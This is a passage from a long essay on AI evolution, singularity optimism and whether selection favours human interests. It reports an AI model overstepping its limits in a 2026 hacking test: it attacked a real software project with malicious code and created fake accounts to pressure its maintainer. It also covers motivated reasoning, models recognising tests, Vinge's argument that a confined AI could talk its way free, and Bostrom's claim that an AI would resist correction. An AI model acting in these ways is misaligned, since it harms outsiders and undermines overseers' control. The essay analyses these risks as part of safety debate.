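An AI lineage that met both conditions would have a new form of inheritance, but it could replace humans without a transition in individuality. Teams of agents that could reproduce only as a team would be a better candidate for such a transition. In Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), the biologist Rob Brooks accepts that AI already meets the basic conditions for evolution. But he points out that growing complexity and teamwork also occur in ordinary evolution, so he doesn't yet count them as evidence of a major transition.

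### The exchange of July 2026

Boudry condensed his criticisms into a commentary, which the same journal published in July with a reply. One dispute was about models that anyone can download and modify. Müller's team had argued that when thousands of hobbyists, companies and criminals each favour different versions, the result looks more like an ecosystem than a farm. Boudry answered that dogs and medieval crops also had thousands of breeders with different tastes, and that this produced many breeds rather than one dangerous type.

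That account is fair for dogs, but some people breed software for evasion. A spammer who keeps whichever bot gets past the filters is a breeder in Boudry's sense, and is selecting for the ability to escape other people's control. Such bots could be a problem long before they reproduce on their own.

In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that breeders of complex AI can judge it only by its outward behaviour, so tests will miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry answers in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders managed for thousands of years without knowing any genetics.

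The difference in scale weakens this answer. A dangerous dog can hurt only the people near it. If an AI model fails badly in one conversation out of ten million, a test of a million conversations has about a 90 per cent chance of missing the failure, but a service that handles 100 million conversations a day would produce about ten such failures in that time.

Müller and colleagues think deception gives AI systems leverage over people, whether it evolved or came from training. Boudry, by contrast, thinks language models only imitate deceptive people in their training data, because a model's future doesn't depend on whether anyone believes it. But it can, because developers keep versions that score well, and a model can sometimes raise its score by misleading the person who grades it. Developers also retrain models they catch deceiving people, so selection works both for and against deception.

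### Dogs, cats, bacteria and worms

Dogs are good evidence that selection can produce obedience, but not of what breeding for intelligence would do, since most domesticated mammals have smaller brains than their wild relatives. A reader of Boudry's essay added that feral dogs stay friendlier than wolves, so an escaped AI might keep some of its docility. That docility might not last long, because people can already undo much of a model's safety training with a little more training.

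Cats are a harder case for Boudry. Most house cats choose their own mates, so he and Friederich consider them only partly domesticated. Feral cats now live across nearly all of Australia and have helped drive more than twenty native mammal species extinct. Boudry is reassured that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and predators rarely wipe out their prey, but that holds best for species that evolved together, and Australian mammals did not evolve with cats. He also expects tame AIs to help people hunt feral ones, a defence the mammals lacked.

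Most domesticated species would do worse in the wild than cats. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of animals and plants that returned to the wild, notes that domestication can leave them poorly suited to life there. Today's AI similarly depends on people, who supply its electricity and make and maintain the expensive chips it needs.

Müller's team also warns that imperfect control selects for whatever escapes it. Antibiotic resistance spreads this way. If a drug kills all but one bacterium in a billion, the survivors pass their resistance on to their descendants.

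*Decision pathways for genetically modified phosphate-solubilizing bacteria* explains that the chance of an escape depends on the mutation rate and the size of the population. The best laboratory containment for engineered bacteria lets through about one cell in 100 billion, according to *From domination to partnership*. At that rate, the chance of at least one escape is about 1 per cent with a billion cells and nearly 100 per cent with a trillion.

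But in the few large field releases of engineered bacteria, the bacteria soon declined or merged into the local population. A replicator that escapes must also outcompete whatever already lives in its new environment. Far fewer than a trillion copies of any AI agent are running, but an agent that looked for a way out would need fewer attempts than one that could escape only by chance.

Boudry considers computer worms the closest precedent for feral AI. Worms have spread by themselves since the 1980s without causing a catastrophe. Defenders have kept up well enough, although worms have been hard to eradicate. Conficker infected millions of computers starting in 2008 and was still on some of them more than ten years later, even though Microsoft had released a fix before it appeared.

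The history of computer worms isn't really a test of natural selection, however. Boudry and Friederich themselves note that most computer viruses copy themselves without variation. Some disguise their code with each copy, but people usually write the improved versions. So although the long record of worms is reassuring about software that copies itself, it is little evidence about software that also improves as it spreads.

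### Facts, timing and precaution

Several of these disagreements are about facts that researchers could check, such as who decides which agents get copied, whether more capable models are harder to control, and whether deceptive habits survive from one version to the next. If the habits return after retraining in forms that are harder to detect, that would support Müller's team, but if they fade with each release, domestication is working.

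The dispute about timing is harder to settle. Müller and colleagues point out that AI systems have already copied themselves without human help in tests. In October Anthropic warned that self-replicating AI may come soon, though Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, considers the threat less novel than it seems. Copying alone isn't evolution, and Boudry thinks dangerous drives would take thousands or even millions of generations of blind selection to evolve.

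Natural selection needn't take long to act on AI systems. A million generations would take about 2,700 years at one a day, but less than two years at one a minute. But each generation of a large model needs a lot of computing, which someone would have to pay for unless its use went unnoticed. Nobody has good evidence on how many generations selection would take, especially if agents redesign themselves.

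Even if everyone agreed on the odds, they would still disagree about precaution. Müller and colleagues appeal to the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying cost-effective action against serious or irreversible harm. They think regulators should plan for the worst outcomes that experts consider possible. Boudry objects that this ignores the harm that giving up a useful technology can do. Opposition to nuclear power, for example, led people to burn more coal, and the air pollution killed many of them. But he allows that irreversible catastrophes may deserve special treatment.

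Boudry and Müller's team differ less in practice than their arguments suggest, since both support a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Such a ban would do little harm, because few legitimate uses of AI require an agent that nobody can recall. Müller's team go much further and want central human control of AI reproduction that is "absolute and complete". Applied strictly, that control could end the free sharing of models, so it needs stronger evidence than the ban does.

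### Measuring whether an AI can evolve

Regulators can't enforce the line between breeding and an ecosystem unless they can tell when a system is crossing it. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking five properties:

- whether the system can copy itself or start new instances
- whether its prompts, memories, adapters, tools or code persist in those copies
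- whether it can change them, for instance by rewriting or further training
- whether rewards, popularity, profit or evasion affect which versions survive
- whether it has access to browsers, cloud computers, robots or an organisation's systems

Developers of powerful agents would keep records of each version's ancestry. They couldn't release an agent that obtains cloud computers or deploys itself without supervision. Each variant would carry a digital signature that its developer could revoke, and would have to pass shutdown tests in unfamiliar conditions.

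Most of these are yes-or-no rules, and they don't measure how close a system is to spreading by itself. Epidemiologists measure how a disease spreads by the average number of people each infected person infects. The equivalent for AI would be the average number of working copies each copy makes without anyone's approval. At 0.9, a thousand escaped agents would shrink to about 350 after ten generations, while at 1.1 they would grow to about 2,600. A safe limit would have to be well below 1, because a lineage that varies might produce a faster-spreading version before it dies out.

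## The arguments that the outcome will be good

The claim that the outcome will be good needs its own arguments, because an AI that stays under its owners' control could still make most people worse off, and one that escaped could in principle treat them well. Some singularity writers do assume a good outcome, as critics often charge. But two of the people who did most to establish the idea came to expect danger, and the optimists differ a good deal in how much they argue for their view.

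### Who expects what

I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever had to make, if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He didn't explain how to make it docile. He opened the same paper by claiming that human survival depended on building such a machine early. By 1998 he suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", according to notes that James Barrat quotes in *Our Final Invention* (2013).

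Vinge thought Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would be no more our tool than we are the tools of rabbits. In his 1993 paper, he names human extinction as one possible result, and perhaps not the most frightening, since people might survive and be treated as people now treat animals. He also argues against two obvious precautions, confinement and built-in rules. A confined machine that thought a million times faster than its guards would have more than a century to plan during each of their hours, and would eventually offer helpful-sounding advice that set it free. Rules strict enough to make the machine safe would also make it less capable, so competition would favour machines without them.

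Kurzweil is an optimist who also writes about danger. *The Singularity is Near* has a long chapter on the promise and peril of genetics, nanotechnology and AI, in which he concedes that nothing can give absolute protection against a strong AI. The 2024 sequel has one chapter on how life is improving and another called "Peril", which covers nuclear weapons, engineered viruses, self-replicating nanomachines, and AI whose goals differ from ours. He is cautiously hopeful because he expects AI to strengthen the defences as well as the threats.

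Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, is much more relaxed. In *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025), he writes that the takeoff has already started and that living through it will probably feel "impressive but manageable". He expects whole classes of jobs to disappear, but he also expects the world to get richer so fast that it can afford new policies. He thinks people will find new things to do, as they did after the Industrial Revolution.

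Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, makes a more careful claim. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024), he expects that, "if everything goes right", most diseases will be defeated and billions of people will escape poverty in the five to ten years after AI becomes smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields. Fifteen months later he published a second essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, about what could go wrong. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI* (2026) quotes his view that it is "deeply unclear" whether our institutions are mature enough for so much power. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) highlights warnings from the essay, including massive job loss.

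The charge of assuming a good outcome fits Altman best. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) goes too far in treating his thesis as "all upside", given his predictions about jobs. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* makes a better complaint, that Altman's essay tries to reassure readers when things will go badly by default. Altman proposes first solving the alignment problem, which means getting AI systems to act on what people collectively want over the long term, and then making superintelligence cheap and widely available. He doesn't explain how to solve the alignment problem, though everything else in the essay depends on it.

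Amodei sets the same problem aside in his 2024 essay, but he tells readers that he is doing so, and he takes it up in his later essay. Kurzweil does argue that the outcome will be good, though some of his arguments are weak. Vinge doesn't assume a good outcome, and Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention we need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

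The optimists' case uses four premises:

1. Technology has improved life and will go on doing so.
2. More intelligent minds have better values.
3. People will merge with the machines, so the machines' success will be their own.
4. Defences will keep pace with new dangers.

Optimists don't need all four arguments. Kurzweil relies mainly on the first, third and fourth, and Altman on the first. The second is the most common answer when people ask why a superintelligence would care about us at all.

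### The record so far

More than four in ten children died before the age of five in 1800, compared with fewer than four in a hundred today. Kurzweil's 2024 book gives many similar figures on literacy, poverty, electricity and violence, and technology drove much of the improvement.

Amodei explains how AI could speed up progress in biology, which a trend line doesn't do. He guesses that about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, accounts for more than half of all progress in the field. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, and many could have come sooner. Biologists had known about the bacterial immune system CRISPR since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. If a shortage of talent is the main limit, large numbers of AIs doing research could make such discoveries ten times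 as fast. Amodei still writes of years instead of days, because cells take time to grow and trials need patients.

That is a good argument for faster medicine, provided the AI does what the people running the laboratories want. It is a weaker argument for a good future overall, because we can't detect a small chance of disaster from a record of improvement. Suppose a civilisation's technology makes life 2 per cent better every year but also has a 0.5 per cent chance each year of destroying everyone. After eighty years, roughly as long as we have had nuclear weapons, about two-thirds of such civilisations would survive, and their historians would all find unbroken progress.

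The natural reply is that people notice the harm technology does and repair it. For example, governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and the layer is recovering. Altman assumes people will do the same with superintelligence when he writes that society will make plenty of mistakes, then learn and adapt.

But repair takes time, and people have to be able to do it. Altman himself calls social media feeds an example of misaligned AI, since they exploit short-term impulses to keep people scrolling against their own long-term wishes. Critics have been making that complaint for more than ten years, and although the feeds don't resist being changed, they are still there because their owners make money from them.

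### Whether smarter machines would be kinder

If morality consists of truths that any sufficiently rational mind would discover and act on, a superintelligence should be morally better than us as well as cleverer. Chalmers discussed this possibility in *The Singularity* and linked it to Kant. Yudkowsky believed something like it in the late 1990s, before he became one of its best-known opponents. Kurzweil, who sees evolution as progress, comes close to this view.

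The standard answer is the orthogonality thesis, which Nick Bostrom set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. A chess program, for example, searches ahead and scores each position by how close it is to winning. If a programmer reverses the sign of the score, the program will search just as deeply for ways to lose, and searching deeper would not turn it back towards winning. Bostrom adds that very different goals call for some of the same intermediate steps, such as staying switched on, gathering resources and preventing changes to the goal. A machine with a harmful goal might therefore resist correction, however well it understood why people objected.

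A believer in moral truth can reply that a mind that fully understood that something was wrong would be moved to stop, and that a chess program understands nothing. Philosophers have argued for centuries about whether moral understanding motivates in this way, without settling it. The thesis is also only about which minds are possible. Engineers don't pick goals at random, and they train today's models on human writing and reward them for behaving well. The behavior of those models is better evidence than the thesis about what such training produces.

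In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, a hacking exercise in a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) confirms that nobody was harmed.

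The institute then replayed the worst run with simulated tools, starting just before the attack. A model on a long task works from a summary of its work so far, so the researchers could edit that summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, report that after about four additions the model usually said, when asked, that the attack was out of scope and would do harm. After sixteen additions it still attacked in every run. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

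This result counts against the idea that understanding brings good conduct. Mythos 5 could give the right moral answer but didn't act on it. The mistakes in its reasoning were also one-sided. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, every clearly invalid argument they found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that it comes from training models to complete tasks, though they had no access to the training details.

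They also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges and counted how often each one tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. When a model did not try, they looked for the reasons in its written reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver an attack | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
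| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 8% | Practical barriers |
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 60% | Practical barriers |
| Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

GPT-6 Astra attacked more often than the less capable GPT-5.5, and Mythos 5 attacked more often than the less capable Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 mostly gave up because they couldn't find a way in, so the difference may partly reflect the stronger models' greater hacking skill. Anthropic's later models behaved far better than Mythos 5 and were no less capable overall, so greater ability doesn't have to bring worse conduct.

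Both trends are hard to interpret. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that someone was testing its alignment in only 2 per cent of runs, while the newer Claude models suspected this much more often. The newer models may have improved, or they may have recognised the test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about which explanation matters more. GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning in 89 per cent of runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, so it may have attacked partly because it believed no real people were involved. The attacks were still outside its instructions.

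Hacking challenges are a narrow setting, and a test with the safeguards off doesn't measure what ordinary users get. Still, if intelligence improved values by itself, conduct should have improved steadily with ability, but it improved in some cases and worsened in others. This fits Bostrom's thesis better. There is also a more practical reason for hope, because the improvement at Anthropic, if real, probably came from people working on it.

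Amodei gives a different reason to expect good values to prevail. He thinks fairness, cooperation and autonomy are a winning strategy, because each small decision in their favour is hard to argue with and the decisions add up. He may well be right about relations among people, but people cooperate most reliably with those who can help them or retaliate. They developed factory farming, which chickens had no way to resist, in the same centuries that they developed the rule of law.

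### Becoming the machines

Kurzweil's main answer to fears about a superintelligence is that humans will become the superintelligence. He expects tiny devices in the brain to connect people's thinking to computers in the 2030s, so that human minds grow along with their technology and keep their values. Altman writes more vaguely that "the merge happens slowly" and that some people will probably choose to plug in.

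By Kurzweil's own dates, people would merge with AI too late for the merger to make AI safe. The dates in Fortune (2026) put the merger about sixteen years after human-level AI. For most of that time, people would live alongside machines that match or exceed them and are not part of them. Kurzweil would answer that the merger is gradual and that a phone already extends its owner's mind. But a person can depend completely on a phone even if the company behind it does not share that person's interests.

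The second difficulty is that humans would have to keep up with the machines they merged with. Amodei estimates that AI systems take in information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. A person wired into such a system would either slow it down or stop checking most of what it did, and those who slowed it down would be at a disadvantage against competitors who didn't. The human share of the combined mind would also keep shrinking if computing grew as fast as Kurzweil expects. It's hard to see why the combined mind would keep following the original brain's values once that brain was a tiny fraction of it.

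His best reply is that values can survive a lot of growth. Adults know far more than they did at six, yet many still love the same people. Vinge took this idea further and became less sure of it. He argued that a mind that never grew would start to repeat itself after a few thousand years, so an immortal mind has to keep growing, and eventually it might have little fellow feeling for the person it once was.

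Vinge had hoped to show that enhancing people would be clearly safer than building AI, but he reports that he couldn't. One of his reviewers pointed out that enhancing individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Millions of years of deadly competition have also shaped human instincts, whereas a mind built from scratch might be gentler. So even if merging preserves human values, that would be good only for people who can trust the humans who merge first, and it would do little for anyone who chose not to merge.

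### Whether defences keep pace

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made the best-known case for giving up dangerous technologies in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000). He argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics are more dangerous than nuclear weapons in that they might not require the rare materials and large industrial effort that a bomb does. An engineered virus, for example, might need only knowledge and a small laboratory, and it would then copy itself. Joy had begun to worry after a conversation with Kurzweil in 1998, and concluded that people should stop pursuing some kinds of knowledge. He cited the renunciation of biological weapons as a precedent.

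Kurzweil replied that a broad ban would deny sick people cures, would need something like a police state to enforce, and would leave the work to people who ignored the ban. The history of biological weapons partly supports him, since the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty and then secretly expanded its programme. He did accept narrow bans, for instance on nanomachines that can replicate in the wild. Against other dangers he relied on defence, and he used computer viruses as his example. People had predicted that viruses would make networks unusable, but defenders had kept them to a nuisance. He granted that computer viruses don't kill anyone directly, but thought society would respond even more strongly to something that did.

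AI has made 2026 a much harder test. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports that researchers have recorded more than 100,000 new software flaws since January, over twice the total for 2025, and that most of the researchers used AI to find them. A flaw that a defender finds first can be fixed before attackers know about it. Kurzweil could point to the security firm VulnCheck's figure that attackers exploit a steady 1.4 per cent of flaws, reported in KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026).

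Even if the share of flaws that are exploited holds steady, though, doubling the total doubles the number exploited, from roughly 700 to 1,400. Other counts rose less. Additions to an American government list of flaws confirmed in attacks rose 37%, according to Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's researchers counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025, an increase of about two-thirds in the monthly rate. The counts use different criteria, but all of them rose.

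Even a published fix can help attackers at first. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to compare the old version of a program with the new one, which shows them where the flaw was. Anyone who hasn't yet installed the update is then exposed.

Defenders may gain over time. Researchers at Cisco's security unit Talos expect the surge to level off once AI has worked through the backlog of old code. Attackers had exploited only one of the 1,415 flaws in Microsoft's October release. Kurzweil's software example has therefore held up fairly well so far, but extending it is a problem.

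A software company can write a fix in days and send it to a billion machines overnight, but nobody can protect human bodies that quickly. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. Britain, the first Western country to authorise a Covid vaccine, did so only in December, after well over a million people had died. That was the fastest vaccine development in history. Most of the delay was in trials and manufacturing, so an AI that designed vaccines instantly would have saved only a few days. AI might speed up the design of a dangerous virus much more than the defence against it, since an attacker doesn't have to run trials.

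The premise becomes almost circular against a misaligned superintelligence, because the defenders would need an AI they could trust that is about as capable as the attacker.

### A break with the past and a future nobody can see

The more the singularity breaks with history, the less history can show about whether it will be good. A forecaster who extends two centuries of falling child mortality assumes that whatever caused the fall will continue. If the singularity replaces those causes, the past trend is no longer evidence of what comes next. Altman avoids this problem by describing technological progress as "one smooth curve", but then he can't also rely on a break. He does still expect the 2030s to be wildly different from any earlier time.

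An optimist can argue that a break in one part of life leaves others unchanged. Altman writes that people will still love their families and swim in lakes. The Industrial Revolution broke the old pattern of incomes, and parents went on looking after their children. That is fair, but two centuries of improvement have depended on people noticing problems and having the power to act on them. Machines more capable than people might well take away that power.

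The other problem is that if nobody can know anything about life after the singularity, as Vinge's horizon implies, nobody can promise that it will be good. Vinge accepted this and made no such promise. He thought the new era "simply too different" for the usual ideas of good and evil. Some prediction may still be possible, since Yudkowsky points out that a weak chess player can predict that Deep Blue will win, but the player can do this only by knowing Deep Blue's goal. For a superintelligence, this raises the alignment problem again. Someone who knew the machine's goals could say something useful about the outcome, but nobody yet has a reliable way to know them.

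Both problems count equally against confident forecasts of doom. Earlier extinctions and conquests are also evidence from before the break, and if we can't foresee a good outcome beyond it, we can't foresee a catastrophe either. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares respond in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that some outcomes are easy to predict even when the details are impossible to predict. For example, we know that an ice cube will melt in a glass of hot water without knowing where each of its molecules will end up.

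Their own easy prediction is that people won't be part of the future after superintelligence, though most other things about that future are unknowable. They argue that companies grow AI through training and don't design its goals, and that a mind needn't end up wanting what its training rewarded. Evolution rewarded people for eating energy-rich food, but people now sweeten drinks with chemicals that contain almost no energy. In their view, very few of the strange things a superintelligence might want would be best achieved by keeping people alive and happy, and it would be able to get what it wanted.

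The reply is logically valid, because someone can forecast doom without seeing past the horizon if they can establish the machine's likely goals and power beforehand. But training differs from melting ice, because it favours some goals over others, while the molecules' collisions don't favour the frozen arrangement. People dispute how strongly training favours the intended goals. Mythos 5 is evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares, because its makers did not want a model that attacks strangers. The later Claude models are some evidence against them, if the improvement isn't just better recognition of tests. Results like these can't support near certainty in either direction.

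However, promising a good outcome requires more confidence than warning of a bad one. A 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify a great deal of caution, and would be too high for anyone to promise that the outcome will be good.

### Who would receive the gains

If alignment works and the machines do what someone asks, whether the result is good for people depends on who is asking. Altman wants superintelligence to be cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any person, company or country. He presents this as a choice for society, not something that will happen by itself.

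Amodei acknowledges more openly that few of the benefits would come automatically. He expects AI to improve health almost by its nature, but sees "no strong reason to believe" that it will favour democracy or peace in the same way. Better propaganda and surveillance would help autocrats. He proposes that a coalition of democracies get ahead in AI, use the lead to gain military superiority, and share the benefits with countries that join it. That would be a good outcome only if the coalition's governments stayed democratic while holding more power than any government has ever had.

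He is also less sure about poverty than about disease. Annual output per person is about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. In what he calls a dream scenario, poor countries grow by 20 per cent a year, which he says would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present level in five to ten years. At that rate, $2,000 becomes about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. China is now at around $13,000, so catching up would take the full ten years even if the population stopped growing.

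The optimistic case is hardest to make for work. Amodei argues that as long as AI does only 90 per cent of a job, people will stay employed doing the other 10 per cent and will be more productive. In the long run, he expects AI to become so good and so cheap that this no longer holds. Altman's comparison with the Industrial Revolution covers only the first stage, because machines in that period replaced some of what workers did, and workers moved to tasks that machines couldn't do. American horses had no such tasks left once engines could pull and carry. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960.

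Unlike horses, people vote, own property and can organise. If output grew tenfold, a 10% tax on it would raise as much as the whole world produces today, which could give everyone a comfortable income. But workers have usually won their share partly because employers needed their labour and governments needed their taxes and their soldiers. The income would last only if whoever controlled the machines kept paying for it after people had nothing left to withhold.

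## Whether evolution favours outcomes that are good for people

Some singularity writers expect the next stage of evolution to produce something better than humans, because evolution has already turned single cells into animals that love their children and write music. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil writes that evolution moves towards greater intelligence, beauty, creativity and love.

Kurzweil's own definition of progress doesn't support the claim that evolution favours outcomes that are good for people. In his 2001 essay, he wrote that evolution increases "order", meaning how well information fits a purpose, "which in evolution is survival". A flu virus that evades last year's vaccine has more order in this sense than its ancestors. So does a wasp that has become better at laying its eggs in live caterpillars, which its larvae then eat from the inside. Parents' love also evolved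 because it made their children more likely to survive.

### Bostrom's two scenarios

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Nick Bostrom called this kind of optimism Panglossian, after the tutor in Voltaire's *Candide* who insists that everything is for the best. On this view, the long rise from unconscious cells to thinking people shows that we can trust evolution, including the evolution of culture and technology, to keep going in a desirable direction. Bostrom replied that the rise may have been lucky, since people could only find themselves on a planet where it had happened, however unlikely it was. Even if it was bound to happen, the conditions behind it could change, and competition could begin to favour things that people don't value.

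He described two ways this could happen while life kept becoming more complex and intelligent. Both mostly concern minds that run as software, such as "uploads", which are copies of human minds made by scanning brains. Software can copy itself in minutes, so competition could change a population of uploads far faster than it could change people.

In the scenario of the mindless outsourcers, an upload that is slow at arithmetic buys a standard module that does it better. It later replaces its memory, language and planning in the same way, because uploads that keep their own fall behind. The economy becomes a network of specialised modules that together do everything minds used to do, but none of them is conscious. It could be richer than any society in history and contain nobody who benefits. Whether this is possible depends on what makes a system conscious, which nobody knows. If any network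 that reasons and plans well enough is conscious, outsourcing would move consciousness from the uploads to the network rather than remove it.

In the other scenario, "all work and no fun", the minds stay conscious but lose what makes their lives worth living. Bostrom's examples include humour, love, games, art, dancing and friendship. People enjoy these things because enjoying them helped their ancestors to survive and have children. Art and jokes, for instance, may have spread because they are hard to fake, and so show possible mates and allies that someone is healthy and clever. Software minds might prove their abilities using fewer resources, by letting others inspect their code. Artistic display would then be wasteful, and minds that dropped it would outcompete the rest. Bostrom feared that the fittest way of life might be constant, repetitive work.

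### The cost of spending a tenth on enjoyment

A small example shows how quickly this could happen. Two lineages of software minds, the savers and the musicians, start with equal resources, and whatever a lineage reinvests doubles by the next generation. The savers reinvest everything. The musicians spend a tenth of their resources on music and reinvest the rest, so their resources grow by a factor of 1.8 each generation instead of 2. After n generations, the musicians' share of all resources is

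0.9ⁿ/(1 + 0.9ⁿ)

| Generations | Musicians' share | Musicians' resources, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 |
| 10 | 26% | 357 times |
| 20 | 11% | 127,000 times |
| 50 | 0.5% | 5.8 trillion times |
| 100 | 0.003% | 3.4 × 10²⁵ times |

Fifty generations would take about 1,250 years for people, but only about four years for software that doubled every month.

The musicians lose nearly all of their share, but they still get richer in every generation as long as there is room to grow. Once growth stops, they get poorer. Suppose total resources stop growing at generation 20 and the two lineages go on competing at the same relative rates. By generation 50 the musicians again have 0.5 per cent of the total, but they have also lost about 95 per cent of what they owned at generation 20.

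The result depends on music being useless to the lineage that makes it. If it made the musicians' other work 11 per cent more productive, they would keep up with the savers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that natural selection often supports wellbeing in this indirect way. Pleasure in eating keeps animals well fed, and pleasure in company helps them to cooperate. Play and curiosity may also make up for the time and energy they take by teaching skills useful later.

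However, evolution preserves both pain and pleasure when they are useful. Usefulness protects enjoyment only in minds that need enjoyment to work well, and nobody knows whether capable software does. The musicians could remove their disadvantage by reinvesting everything now and enjoying their music after the competition ends, but only if it does end and they still want music by then.

### Bostrom's condition

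The musicians would also keep their share if someone taxed the savers so that they, too, could reinvest only nine-tenths of their resources. Bostrom proposed a remedy of this kind. He argued that if beings with values like ours are at a disadvantage, they can survive in the long run only by controlling evolution, which means changing what makes a lineage successful. He thought this would require a "singleton", a single decision-making body at the highest level that can enforce its rules everywhere and prevent any threat to its own position. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine, and it could leave most of life alone.

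The rules have to apply everywhere because evaders grow faster. If 99 per cent of the economy pays the tax and 1 per cent evades it, the evaders' resources grow 11 per cent faster each generation and equal everyone else's after about 44 generations. A partial agreement therefore delays the problem, which may be valuable if people use the time well.

A singleton would also be dangerous. Bostrom conceded in *What Is a Singleton?* (2006) that if one goes bad, the whole civilisation goes bad. People have usually escaped a bad government by moving abroad or because a rival defeated it, but neither could happen under a singleton. A singleton might prevent competition from removing what people value, but only by making everything depend on one authority.

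### What the parts of larger organisms gave up

Earlier evolutionary transitions offer some evidence about whether joining something larger benefits those who join. The bacteria that became mitochondria did extremely well by number of descendants, since nearly every complex cell contains some. But they lost their independence, as well as 1,000 to 3,000 genes by the count in *The curious case of vanishing mitochondria* (Karnkowska and Hampl, 2016). *From Endosymbiont to Host-Controlled Organelle* (Gabaldón and Huynen, 2007) found that the host's proteins had replaced the bacterium's own in copying DNA, dividing and transporting materials.

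The host, by contrast, can sometimes do without its mitochondria. *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism that lives in animals' guts, has none. Its relatives in other low-oxygen environments still need theirs, often to assemble the iron-sulphur clusters in essential proteins. The ancestors of *Monocercomonoides* acquired bacterial genes that do this job elsewhere in the cell, and the mitochondria eventually disappeared. This was the only known case when Karnkowska and Hampl described it. It shows that even after more than a billion years, a part can be lost once something else can do its work.

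Worker ants gain a guarded nest and a share of the colony's food, but they mostly give up having young. Turner, Bell-Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *Larger colony sizes favour greater division of labour between queens and workers*, compared 546 species. The workers are completely sterile in 42 per cent of them and can produce only sons in another 47 per cent. In 95 per cent of the species with data, even workers that can reproduce leave no offspring while the colony has a queen. *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* describes social insect workers that stop other workers from reproducing by removing their eggs and attacking those whose ovaries are developing.

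Worker ants' loss of the ability to reproduce isn't always permanent. Turner and colleagues estimate that complete sterility evolved about 17 times in ants and disappeared about 20 times. But the change back took many generations, so it didn't help the workers that were already sterile.

An evolutionary transition can succeed and still be bad for its members by human standards, because selection favours larger units that leave more copies of themselves. A member's freedom matters only through its effect on the larger unit, and that effect is often harmful, as when one cell in a body divides without restraint and becomes a cancer. Selection among larger units therefore tends to remove their members' ability to vary and reproduce independently, a process Rainey calls "de-Darwinization". He thinks humans are extremely unlikely to evolve into something like a beehive, but he also thinks the result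 would be "truly horrific" to people alive today.

Selection could also make people in such a society content with their role, but contentment that evolved because it kept workers productive would be weak evidence that their lives were good. Most people today want to choose their work, refuse some orders and decide whether to have children.

Even the exchange of independence for security may not be typical. *Coevolution of Codependent Hosts and Symbionts* (Lynch, Joshi and González-Casanova, 2026) argues that two partners can become unable to live apart even though neither is better off than before. For example, some bacteria carry small rings of DNA that produce both a poison and a short-lived antidote. A cell that loses the ring soon runs out of antidote and dies, so the bacteria depend on DNA that may never have helped them.

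In their mathematical model, the smaller partner usually evolves to exploit its host. Exploitation is more likely when the smaller partner reproduces much faster than the host or can move between unrelated hosts, because it can then spread even if it harms its host. Both conditions would apply if people were the hosts and AI the smaller partner, since companies often replace AI models and supply each one to millions of unrelated users. However, the mathematical model assumes random mutation, whereas developers and customers can reject an AI that harms them if they notice the harm.

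### Institutions that no longer need people

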